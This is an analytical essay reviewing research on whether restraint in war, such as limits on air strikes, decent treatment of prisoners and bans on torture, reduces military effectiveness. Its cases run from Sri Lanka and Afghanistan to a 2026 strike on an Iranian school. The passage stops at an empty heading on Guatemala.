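In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010), Lyall tested the popular belief that democracies are worse at fighting insurgencies, using 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. He matched democracies with autocracies that had fought similar wars, because famous democratic defeats don't show whether autocracies do any better. Democracies were no more likely to lose, and their wars lasted no longer. Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups, but the popular belief rested on much weaker comparisons.

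This doesn't show that restraint has no military disadvantage, because democracies are not reliably restrained. In *Restraint or Propellant*, Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 non-combatants in interstate wars. Signing a treaty is no better as a measure of restraint. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco examined every interstate war from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians. To test the effect of restraint, researchers have to code how armies behaved rather than their government's type or treaty commitments.

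Democracies seem to win fewer of their long wars. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) considers two opposing explanations besides selection, but selection alone could produce much of the pattern. If democracies mostly start wars they expect to win quickly, their long wars will include many that they misjudged.

### Sri Lanka's victory and Syria's collapse

People who think restraint loses wars often point to Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers had fought since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east, and the government destroyed them between 2006 and 2009. Plakoudas writes that in the final months the army used mass violence to cut the Tigers off from Tamil civilians. He argues that the victory fits Downes's four conditions, since the Tamils were a minority, lived in a limited area, strongly supported the Tigers, and were separated by sea from their sympathisers in southern India.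 A United Nations panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in those final months, many of them when the army shelled areas where it had told them to shelter. The panel also found that the Tigers had kept civilians in the war zone as a buffer and shot people who tried to leave.

Sri Lanka's military victory over the Tamil Tigers in 2009 was complete, and no separatist war has followed it. However, the worst killing came after the army captured Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative capital, in early January 2009. By then the Tigers were already losing ground on every front. Their eastern commander had broken with them in 2004 and taken thousands of fighters with him, the navy had been sinking their supply ships, and the army had recruited tens of thousands of extra soldiers. Government forces had also bombed and killed Tamil civilians in the 1980s and 1990s without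 winning, so brutality alone can't explain why they won in 2009.

A rule against shelling the shelters would probably have slowed the army and led to more deaths among its soldiers. The delay could have mattered, since foreign governments were calling for a ceasefire and the Tigers' leaders might have escaped. But it seems unlikely that the Tigers could have recovered the ground they had lost. The government faced moderate consequences abroad, including United Nations investigations and the loss of European trade preferences in 2010.

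The Tigers were also unrestrained. They were known for suicide bombings, and in 1991 they assassinated Rajiv Gandhi, a former Indian prime minister. India, which had once trained Tamil fighters, banned the group the next year. The Tigers' brutality helped isolate them, and their isolation was one of the conditions for the government's success.

Other cases go both ways. Plakoudas adds two successes for mass violence: Saddam Hussein's suppression of the Shia uprising in Iraq in 1991 and the Bolsheviks' use of poison gas against the Tambov peasants in 1919–21. Pakistan killed civilians on a huge scale in what is now Bangladesh in 1971, and lost the territory that same year, after India intervened. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad bombed towns and used chemical weapons, and for several years appeared to have won, so a dataset that closed in 2020 could have listed Syria as a success. But rebels took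 Damascus in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks. Assad's Russian and Iranian allies were busy with other wars, so brutality may not have caused the collapse.

### Peace afterwards and rebellions that never start

A government may also want to prevent the next war. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a statistical study of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006, which found that peace lasted longer when the government had committed mass killings during the fighting. The result held after the researchers accounted for when governments are likely to use mass killing. Mass killing by the government after a war has ended, however, may bring the fighting back sooner. This is one of the strongest findings in favour of brutality, but the study measured how long peace lasted, so it doesn't show whether the killing helped the government win.

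Brandsch argues that most research looks for the benefits of massacres in the places where they happen, when it should look at their effect on people elsewhere. In November 1941 German soldiers came to Baranivka, a Ukrainian village where partisans had killed three of their men. The villagers couldn't or wouldn't name the attackers, so the Germans shot ten men chosen at random and burned most of the houses. This may well have turned Baranivka against them for good, but the Germans could still have gained if a hundred other villages heard the story and decided to keep the partisans out.

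Brandsch applies the same reasoning to countries with several ethnic groups, where a government might crush one rebellion to discourage others. Using data on recent ethnic conflicts, he finds evidence that governments use more violence against civilians when more groups are watching, and that fewer rebellions follow. If he is right, a study that scores each war separately will underestimate the benefits of brutality. But governments with many restless minorities differ from others in many ways, and it is hard to attribute the absence of a rebellion to any one policy. Foreign governments may also respond to the violence with sanctions, cuts in aid or an invasion.

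### Rebels who attack the public

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Max Abrahms, 2006) examines the same question for the weaker side, using 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organisations. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Hezbollah achieved two, when foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli troops left Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers achieved the third by gaining control of parts of Sri Lanka. Both groups attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. The groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their policy goals.

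The sample is small and slightly biased toward finding that terrorism fails. It includes only groups designated as terrorist organizations in 2001 or later, so it leaves out earlier successes such as Algeria's National Liberation Front, which bombed cafés in the 1950s and took power in 1962. Abrahms later compared 125 violent campaigns and again found that attacks on civilians won fewer concessions than attacks on military targets.

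Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes a better comparison, among 104 rebel groups that fought full-scale civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She counts rebels as terrorists if they systematically use indiscriminate violence against the public to influence a wider audience. Killing suspected informers doesn't count, because almost all rebels do it. Her study therefore tests only one kind of brutality, and many of the groups she doesn't count as terrorists were also violent. Weak groups may turn to terrorism because they are losing, so she controlled for factors that could affect both the choice of terrorism and the outcome. Rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win outright or reach a settlement, but their wars lasted longer. Terrorism may therefore help a group survive while making its political aims harder to achieve.

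Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) reaches a more favourable conclusion about terrorism's effectiveness. Using monthly data on African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, Thomas found that governments were more likely to invite rebels to negotiate, and offered them more concessions, after the rebels had carried out more terrorist attacks. Her result and Fortna's can both be true, since a government might offer talks to stop bombings in its capital while becoming less willing to share power with the bombers. Thomas measures negotiations and concessions during the war, whereas Fortna measures how the war ended. Thomas's measure is arguably the relevant one for a group that mainly wants recognition or a place in negotiations.

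Jessica Stanton, in *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016), argues that violence against civilians does more harm to governments and rebels that depend on support at home or abroad, and that these groups are the most likely to avoid it. A rebel movement that needs foreign recognition for a new state can't easily bomb markets, while one funded by diamonds may not care about its reputation. This is good evidence about why groups choose restraint, but it makes the effect of restraint harder to measure. Restrained rebels may win more often because they had more support to begin with.

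### Campaigns without weapons

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute the difference mostly to the number of participants, since far more people will join a strike or a boycott than a guerrilla band, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on a crowd that includes their own relatives. Their later book of the same name treats nonviolence as a cause of the higher success rate. According to Levine's notes on the book, it also finds that successful nonviolent campaigns more often lead to durable democracies.

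The selection effect is a serious problem here because a movement's size affects both its tactics and its chances of winning. A movement that most of the capital supports can hold large protests and doesn't need rifles. A small minority in a distant province may take up arms because nobody would notice a march. If popular movements choose nonviolence and isolated ones choose violence, nonviolence will look effective even if it has no effect. Stephan and Chenoweth controlled for many features of the country and the regime, but they could not observe how many people were willing to join before each campaign chose its methods.

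Critics also dispute which campaigns belong on the list. Researchers can easily miss a nonviolent campaign that the police break up in its first week, while an armed group that fails just as badly may leave enough dead to be recorded. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent also included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. This is some evidence that strict nonviolence isn't necessary, although the rioters mostly threw stones and petrol bombs and did not form armies.

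Success rates have since fallen. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. Chenoweth blames smaller campaigns, too much reliance on street demonstrations, and governments that have learned how to divide and outlast protesters. Only about 8% of violent revolutions succeeded, so nonviolent ones went from being about twice as likely to succeed to more than four times as likely. Most unarmed movements now fail, but these figures are no evidence that taking up arms would improve their odds.

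## What restraint costs the soldiers who practise it

A restrained army can win its war and still lose soldiers whom heavier firepower would have saved. The best-documented case is Afghanistan after July 2009, when General McChrystal limited air strikes and artillery fire on homes. Far fewer civilians died in air strikes afterwards. It is harder to tell whether the limits led to more soldiers' deaths, because the United States was sending many more troops into the worst fighting at the same time.

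### The 2009 directive and "courageous restraint"

McChrystal issued his tactical directive on 2 July 2009, weeks after taking command of ISAF. The full text is secret, but the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the parts that ISAF released. Troops could use air strikes, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only under a few conditions, which McChrystal did not make public. Afghan forces had to be the first to enter any Afghan house. Commanders could still defend their troops by any means if nothing else would counter the threat.

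McChrystal conceded that holding back "entails risks to our troops", but argued that alienating the population would create much greater risks. "The Taliban cannot militarily defeat us - but we can defeat ourselves," he wrote. According to Stars and Stripes' *McChrystal orders troops to avoid night raids*, he thought the population's trust would eventually protect soldiers better than anything else.

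In a 2017 interview, Joseph Felter, a former Special Forces officer, described the choice facing a platoon under fire from a house that may also contain a family. The platoon can call in an air strike, fight its way to the building, or walk away. The air strike is safest for the soldiers. Fighting their way in lets them see whom they are shooting at, but some of them may die. If they walk away, the gunmen survive to fight again. The directive pushed platoons away from the air strike and towards the other two options.

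ISAF called this "courageous restraint". Felter and Shapiro quote its advisers' view that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in the south, proposed a medal for it, but the idea got little support.

The standard success story comes from Garmsir, a district in Helmand province, in January 2010. The Taliban spread a rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, and a crowd pelted Marines with rocks and bricks. Several suffered concussions and other serious injuries. Their rules allowed them to use force, but they held their fire until the crowd learned that the rumour was false and went home. In the following months their battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely thanks to tips from residents. The story fits McChrystal's reasoning, but the tips may have come from good relations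 that the battalion already had with residents before the riot. Holding fire against people throwing bricks is also easier to justify than refusing an air strike on men with machine guns.

### Complaints from the field

Many soldiers thought the rules put them in danger. Felter and Shapiro describe a platoon of Army Rangers that came under fire from a compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon's own weapons could not get through the thick walls. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. A British sergeant in Helmand agreed that ISAF had been killing too many civilians, but complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back". An American officer said in 2010 that ISAF was "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory".

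Some people blamed the directive for failures that had other causes. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed a patrol near Ganjgal, in Kunar province, and killed five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter while calls for support went unanswered. Survivors blamed the new rules. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Army's investigators instead blamed poor planning, weak leadership in the command post and confused reporting. Planners had assigned the aircraft to another operation, and the command post failed to call them back.

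General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and found that some lower commanders had been adding their own restrictions. They had a reason to, since an officer could expect an inquiry from the Afghan president if his air strike killed a family and was less likely to face one if he refused a strike. Each extra layer of approval took time during a firefight. Petraeus's revised directive, which ISAF (2010) published in part, banned such additions and put more emphasis on self-defence.

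He also tightened one rule by requiring commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving a strike, unless ISAF or Afghan forces were at risk. Tad Oelstrom, a retired American general, told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference" between the two approaches.

### What the casualty figures can show

The civilian figures are the clearest. Kolenda and colleagues report how many sorties released a weapon each year and how many civilians died in international air operations.

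| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorties that released a weapon | 2,050 | 2,517 | 2,678 | 1,975 |
| Civilians killed | 359 | 171 | 187 | 126 |
| Sorties per civilian killed | 5.7 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 15.7 |

Civilian deaths fell by about half between 2009 and 2010, even though aircraft released weapons on 23% more sorties. So the directive did not stop ISAF from using air power. General John Allen, who took over from Petraeus, said most of the ordnance fell in open areas, which suggests the rules mattered in only a small share of battles.

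The directive's wording probably explains little of the improvement. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a study for the American military, found that most of the directive repeated earlier ones. It received more priority than they had because McChrystal kept questioning his officers about it. In Felter and Shapiro's data, the number of civilian casualties ISAF caused per combat incident began falling in late May 2009, before the directive existed. The outcry over a disastrous air strike in Farah province earlier that month may explain some of that fall.

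The figures for soldiers are much harder to interpret. American deaths from hostile fire rose sharply after the directive, but the number of American troops in Afghanistan also roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010. Kolenda and colleagues therefore divide deaths by the number of troops deployed. They focus on ground combat, where soldiers are most likely to need air support, and leave out roadside and suicide bombs, which caused 60% of the hostile-fire deaths in 2010. The death rate in ground combat peaked in 2010 at 19% above its 2006 level, then fell to about 7% below that level in 2012. They conclude with "high confidence" that the reforms did not put troops at greater risk.

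That is too confident, because comparing 2006 with 2012 skips the period in dispute. McChrystal's version was in force from July 2009 until August 2010, and the death rate peaked in 2010. It then fell by 26% in a year, according to Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, after Petraeus had stopped commanders from adding restrictions. A critic could use these numbers to argue that McChrystal's rules killed soldiers. Kolenda attributes the peak to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak. This probably accounts for much of it, but dividing deaths by troop numbers can't separate the effect of that fighting from the effect of the rules. The calculation also uses year-end troop numbers, which makes the risk look too low while a force is growing. Kolenda helped to design the policy, so he was partly judging his own work.

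An analysis that leaves out bombs may miss ways that restraint endangers soldiers and ways that it protects them. A gunman who escapes because a commander refused a strike can bury a bomb the following week, but a villager who trusts the soldiers may tell them where it is.

JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper with the same title as the 2010 study, found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties", but it does not give the figures behind this conclusion. The 2010 study included a chart of a special operations task force's casualties per operation, but the military blacked it out before releasing the study. A better test would compare units whose commanders had added the restrictions that Petraeus removed with similar units nearby whose commanders had not.

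### The argument for fewer limits

The High Level Military Group, whose members include retired senior officers, examined eight cases, including a 2010 offensive in Helmand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Complex Battlefield* reports that the group concluded that "unquestionably, troops are exposed to greater danger, and indeed die" because of the care their armies take. One of its members, the retired air force general David Deptula, accepts that armies must obey the law of armed conflict, but argues they should not go beyond it at the expense of military effectiveness. He asked how it could be moral to hold back air power to avoid possible civilian deaths when the Islamic State was certain to go on committing atrocities.

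The group's claim is almost certainly true of some battles, as McChrystal had admitted. The disagreement is about whether the rules later saved enough soldiers to make up for those who died because of them. The answer depends heavily on the number of later attacks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an air strike on a house would harm two civilians, and that one insurgent attack in fifty kills a soldier. For such an incident in Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues give both one and six as the number of extra attacks over the next six weeks. Refusing the strike therefore saves an average of 0.02 soldiers' lives if one is right, and 0.12 if six is right. If soldiers storm the house instead, with a 5% chance that one of them dies, the average loss is 0.05 lives. So the rule saves soldiers overall if there would be six extra attacks, but not if there would be one. Even then it might be right,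 because it spares two civilians and may have slower benefits that the studies miss.

In *Fighting Irregular Wars Well*, published in The Strategy Bridge, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired officer at the US Army War College, treats risk in war as a fixed quantity that an army divides among civilians, its own soldiers and the mission. If the army removes all the risk to civilians and its soldiers won't accept more, the mission fails. Pfaff blames overly strict rules for helping the Islamic State establish itself in Iraq and Syria, and cites a press report that 75% of air missions against it returned without dropping a weapon.

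Caution there had causes besides strict rules. One person Kolenda and colleagues interviewed attributed it mainly to doubts about intelligence from local allies, and a pilot gains little by bombing a doubtful target. Better sensors, smaller bombs and better training can also reduce the danger to civilians without increasing the danger to soldiers. Looser rules can themselves harm soldiers, because those who take part in killing civilians may be more likely to suffer post-traumatic stress or kill themselves. Pfaff himself does not think looser rules make victory more likely, since harming civilians can also lose a war.

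### When the enemy knows the rule

McChrystal's staff announced the limits on air strikes in June 2009, so the Taliban knew their general terms. Asked whether the limits would encourage insurgents to take cover behind civilians, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009), "They already are." The limits therefore didn't start the practice, but they could give insurgents a reason to do it more.

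How much a rule limiting air strikes on villages encourages insurgents to fight from them depends on what else threatens insurgents there. In an invented example, a gunman who attacks from open ground has a 10% chance of being killed in an air strike. In a village, he has an 8% chance of being killed in an air strike and a 4% chance of being killed in a raid after someone informs on him. His total risk there is about 12%, so he stays in the open. If a rule cuts his air-strike risk in the village to 2%, his total there falls to about 6% and he moves in. But if the rule also makes villagers more willing to inform, and his risk from raids rises to 9%, his total is about 11% and he stays in the open.

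ISAF kept up this second kind of pressure. Kolenda and colleagues report that night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. By ISAF's count, insurgents carried out significantly fewer attacks within a kilometre of populated areas in October 2012 than in January 2010. This is evidence against the fear that the rules would draw the fighting into villages, although the extra troops may have driven insurgents out. The comparison also starts six months after the directive, so it would miss an early move into villages.

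Keeping the exact conditions secret also made the rules harder to exploit, because a gunman in a house could not know when a commander would invoke self-defence. Checking whether civilians were actually there could also remove the protection that insurgents were counting on. The 2010 study describes a unit that brought local leaders into its decisions. Elders phoned the owners of a compound, who said that they had left the day before and the Taliban had taken it over, and the unit then decided to strike it.

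Predictable routines can be as dangerous as limits on firepower. ISAF units often visited the sites of air strikes to check for civilian casualties. According to the same study, the Taliban appear to have learned this and prepared ambushes. Aerial video could sometimes replace these visits, but in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later confirmed civilian casualties, the first review from the air had missed them.

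The rules may also have harmed civilians. Felter and Shapiro argue that the limits on firepower "protected the Taliban as well", and that this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths. In their data, the civilian casualties ISAF caused fell from about 0.04 to 0.02 per combat incident, while insurgents caused about 0.15 throughout, so the total fell from 0.19 to 0.17. If the rules let the Taliban fight 12% more often, civilian casualties would be as high as before. Combat increased in the summer of 2009, as it usually did in the fighting season, but nobody knows how much the rules contributed.

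### Looser American rules after 2017

The first Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) cites a Brown University report that international air strikes killed about 330% more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. The US military called the report "one-sided", according to Courthouse News. The United States also carried out more strikes as it reduced its ground forces, so the looser rules may explain only part of the increase.

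In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, supported by specialist staff and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to cut both. That September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

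Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). American records still listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noted the change in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. These details come from *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to flag outdated information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, also lists staffing cuts and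 a "gutted civilian-protection office" as causes.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision. How much the AI contributed is still unclear, because a person who approves a target may be relying on a system that nobody has asked to check the data. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

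Checking the Minab target properly would barely have reduced the military effect of the US strikes. The school had no military value, so the strike wasted two missiles. In the Rangers' case, by contrast, the rule protected gunmen who were really there. CNA's *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023), which draws on an analysis of thousands of incidents, reports that many involved troops who mistook civilians for military targets. Rules that prevent such mistakes save lives and also keep troops from wasting ammunition.

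Planners can't know in advance which targets are mistakes, so they have to check all of them. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If each check took an analyst an hour, 1,000 targets would take 100 analysts ten hours. On the opening day of a war, a delay that long could let aircraft and commanders escape. But for buildings, analysts can do most of this work before the war starts. At Minab, analysts had noticed the change seven years earlier. Connecting their system to the main database would have taken money and staff time but would not have slowed the attack. Checks are more likely to reduce military effectiveness when the target is a mobile missile launcher that may leave within minutes.

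## The treatment of prisoners and the use of torture

Rules about targets can protect civilians who have never heard of them, but rules about prisoners depend more on what people believe. A soldier considering surrender has to guess what his captors will do to him. If he expects them to shoot him, he may as well keep fighting, so an army that treats prisoners decently may win some battles with less fighting. But an army that also bans torture gives up an interrogation method that many governments think they need.

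### The decision to surrender

Ryan Grauer's *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012) attributes surrender mainly to self-preservation. Soldiers give up when surrender seems better than fighting on, so their decision depends on what they expect in captivity as well as their position on the battlefield.

Suppose a surrounded soldier has a 30% chance of dying if he fights on. As a prisoner he has a 5% chance of dying if the enemy treats prisoners well and a 65% chance if it treats them badly. Let b be the probability he gives to good treatment. Surrender is the safer choice when

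0.05b + 0.65(1 − b) < 0.30,

which requires b to be above about 58%. If he thinks good and bad treatment are equally likely, he puts his risk as a prisoner at 35% and keeps fighting, even if the enemy would in fact have treated him well.

A soldier's officers have a reason to tell him that the enemy kills prisoners, because he is less likely to surrender if he believes it. They can also threaten to shoot anyone who tries to give up. The enemy has to convince him that it spares prisoners, using evidence he can check, such as letters from captured comrades or the return of wounded prisoners.

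### Evidence from wars between states

Germany's war against the Soviet Union is an extreme test of whether mistreating prisoners makes the enemy fight harder. Two of every three Soviet prisoners held by Germany died before the war ended, according to a Rutgers interview with the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace. Germany still took about three million Soviet prisoners in 1941, but many belonged to encircled armies running out of food and ammunition, and few can have known how Germany would treat them. German commanders later complained that an order to shoot captured political officers was making Soviet troops fight harder, and Hitler suspended it in 1942. The commanders may have been right, but Stalin had also threatened the families of officers who surrendered, and the Red Army was fighting better for other reasons.

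In the last weeks of the war, many German soldiers marched west to surrender to the Americans or British instead of the Red Army. Differences in training or morale can't explain this choice, because the soldiers belonged to one army and were choosing between captors at the same time. But the choice shows only which captor they preferred. They were going to lose anyway, and they might have surrendered to the Red Army if they'd had no alternative.

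The Lieber Institute's *Surrender as a Weapon* describes how Iraqi soldiers surrendered by the tens of thousands in the opening days of the American-led ground attack in 1991. The attackers had dropped leaflets promising good treatment, but they had also bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks, which gave the soldiers other reasons to stop fighting.

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies win about 80% of their wars. They also argue that enemy soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect better treatment. Democracies' winning record makes this hard to test, because soldiers are more likely to surrender to an army that is beating them. Democracies would therefore take many prisoners even if expected treatment had no effect on whether soldiers surrendered.

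Regime type also only roughly predicts how states treat prisoners. Wallace's *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (2012) compared prisoner abuse across all interstate wars from 1898 to the early 2000s. Democracies showed more restraint, but just under a quarter of autocracies treated prisoners fairly well. Russia and Japan, both autocracies, treated each other's captured soldiers relatively humanely in their 1904–05 war.

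Wallace found more abuse in long wars of attrition and in wars for territory. Soldiers may resist more stubbornly in such wars whatever they expect from captivity. If so, this selection effect would cause a simple comparison of abusive and humane captors to overstate how much abuse increases resistance.

Another explanation, from Lehmann and Zhukov's *Until the Bitter End?* (2019), is that surrender spreads from one battle to the next. A soldier can't hold a position alone, so his decision depends on whether he expects his comrades to fight, which he judges by what soldiers in similar positions did recently. Data on conventional battles in all interstate wars from 1939 to 2011 support this. Good treatment could still have an effect, because soldiers who hear that another unit surrendered may also hear how it was treated. The claim that decent treatment encourages surrender is credible, but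 the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Insurgents who want to stop fighting

Most of this evidence covers uniformed soldiers fighting for states, who are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured. A captured insurgent usually has no such status, and the government can try him for treason or murder. If he expects to be executed, the promise of good treatment in prison may not persuade him to surrender. The government would probably also have to promise his release, as the sultan's amnesty did in Dhofar.

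An insurgent also has options that a surrounded soldier lacks. He can bury his rifle and go home, which may be safer than reporting to a police station where an informer for the rebels might see him. If he does surrender, his former comrades may punish his family. The government therefore needs to protect those who surrender and their families, as well as treat prisoners decently.

Albrecht and Koehler (2018) interviewed soldiers who had deserted the government's army in the Syrian civil war and reached Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon. Moral grievances and fear explained individual decisions to desert better than opportunities to escape and safe havens, which explained them poorly. This suggests that a promise of safety may not be enough by itself to persuade soldiers to desert. However, the interviews covered only men who had deserted and left the country, and soldiers who stayed might have had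 the same grievances and fears.

Rebel organisations can also make surrender harder. Tamil Tiger fighters carried cyanide capsules to kill themselves before anyone could make them talk. When a government is known for torture, rebel leaders can more easily require this of their fighters, and the government loses both the surrender and the information.

### True information from the torture chamber

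Torture could produce true information more slowly than ordinary questioning, or produce information quickly without helping to win a war. The best evidence on whether the information is true comes from the Spanish Inquisition's detailed records of what its prisoners said. *Anatomy of Torture* (Hassner 2022) concludes that torture sometimes made prisoners reveal truths they would otherwise have withheld, but that it worked slowly and produced fragments at best.

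One of Hassner's sources lists 1,046 cases from the tribunal in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. The inquisitors tortured 123 of the suspects, 29% of whom confessed, according to a blog post on his research, *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020). Every confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction. The inquisitors usually spent months or years building a case before they tortured a suspect. They then told the suspect to speak the truth, but asked no specific questions. Tortured and untortured witnesses gave corresponding accounts of people, places and events, according to Hassner's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020).

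Hassner also traced twelve members of a secret Jewish community in Mexico City. Violante Rodríguez, arrested in April 1595, refused to name anyone for nine months. Then the inquisitors tightened a rope around her three times, and she named five people, including her daughter. But Hassner notes that across the twelve cases, other witnesses had already given, without torture, every name that torture produced.

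The historian François Soyer (2017) reads the Inquisition's records very differently. He describes inquisitors who assumed guilt and asked leading questions, and prisoners who told them what they wanted to hear. Between 1628 and 1632, people in Madrid confessed under torture that they had whipped a statue of Christ and that it had spoken to them. In Alicante and Valencia, a series of trials collapsed after more than forty defendants took back their confessions.

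Practice may have varied between tribunals, so both accounts can be partly right. Soyer's examples still weaken the test that Hassner uses. Agreement between witnesses is good evidence only if the interrogators didn't feed them the same story, and a prisoner who talks in his cell without being tortured may do so because he fears torture.

The difficulty is worse when interrogators want new information. Suppose they torture 100 detainees, of whom 40 know where a weapons cache is. Twenty of the 40 reveal a real cache, ten name a false location and ten stay silent. Of the 60 who know nothing, 45 invent a location to stop the pain. The interrogators now have 75 locations, of which 20 (27%) are real. Those 20 may be useful if checking a location only means opening a shed, but if it means breaking into a family's home at night, checking all 75 means breaking into 55 homes that contain no weapons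 cache.

Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion but is much further from real torture. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which participants in painfully cold water played a game and could reveal true or false information to an opponent. The cold made them more likely to give false information, and the effect grew as the temperature fell from 10 degrees to 1. Unlike these volunteers, who had little to lose, a tortured prisoner may know that a lie will bring more pain.

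### Torture compared with ordinary questioning

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, on at least 39 of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent more than three years reviewing over six million pages of CIA records. Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices* reproduces the staff's main findings, including that the techniques were "not an effective means" of obtaining accurate information or cooperation. Seven of the 39 detainees subjected to the techniques produced no intelligence.

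That figure alone doesn't prove much, because the other 32 produced something. The important question is whether they did so because of the techniques. The foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) says the CIA had concluded before 2001 that coercion would "probably result in false answers". Committee staff did not interview CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way, but they used interviews the CIA's inspector general had already done.

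In its reply, the CIA (2013) admitted that it had never made a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and that contractors who helped design them had also helped judge their effectiveness. But it rejected the claim that the programme had produced no unique intelligence that disrupted plots, led to captures or saved lives. The Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee* (2015) records that Republican members of the Senate Intelligence Committee also disputed the finding that the techniques were ineffective, and that former CIA directors wrote that the interrogations had saved lives.

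The CIA's defence covers the whole detention programme, which included ordinary questioning and keeping suspects locked up, so valuable intelligence from the programme did not necessarily come from torture. The CIA took no position on whether other methods would have obtained the same intelligence, calling the answer "unknowable".

Both sides of the debate over whether torture works cite the cases of individual prisoners. Sullivan (2014) recounts two of the best known. The FBI agent who questioned Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect, said that under conventional questioning Zubaydah identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the 2001 attacks, and that he stopped talking when the CIA tortured him. The CIA said that Mohammed gave no useful intelligence until interrogators had deprived him of sleep for seven and a half days and waterboarded him 183 times. Each agency was describing its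 own methods, and neither could start over with the same prisoner to test a different method.

A fair test would randomly assign similar prisoners to torture or ordinary questioning, which nobody should do. Hassner asks people who claim to know which works better, "When did we run such an awful experiment?" The Texas Law Review article *Toward a Science of Torture?* goes slightly further, finding no evidence that torture is more effective than lawful interrogation and some reason to think that interviews based on research into persuasion and memory work best.

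*Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner's summary of his papers, maintains that history contains nothing even remotely like the case defenders of torture often imagine, in which a captured terrorist knows where a bomb is about to explode. A German case comes fairly close. In 2002 a Frankfurt police chief had an officer threaten a boy's kidnapper with severe pain, and the kidnapper quickly revealed where the boy was, but he had already killed him. The police knew they had the right man, could check his answer at once, and did not have to carry out the threat. Emergencies in which police know this much but still lack the one fact they need are probably very rare.

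### Torture and later killings in Guatemala

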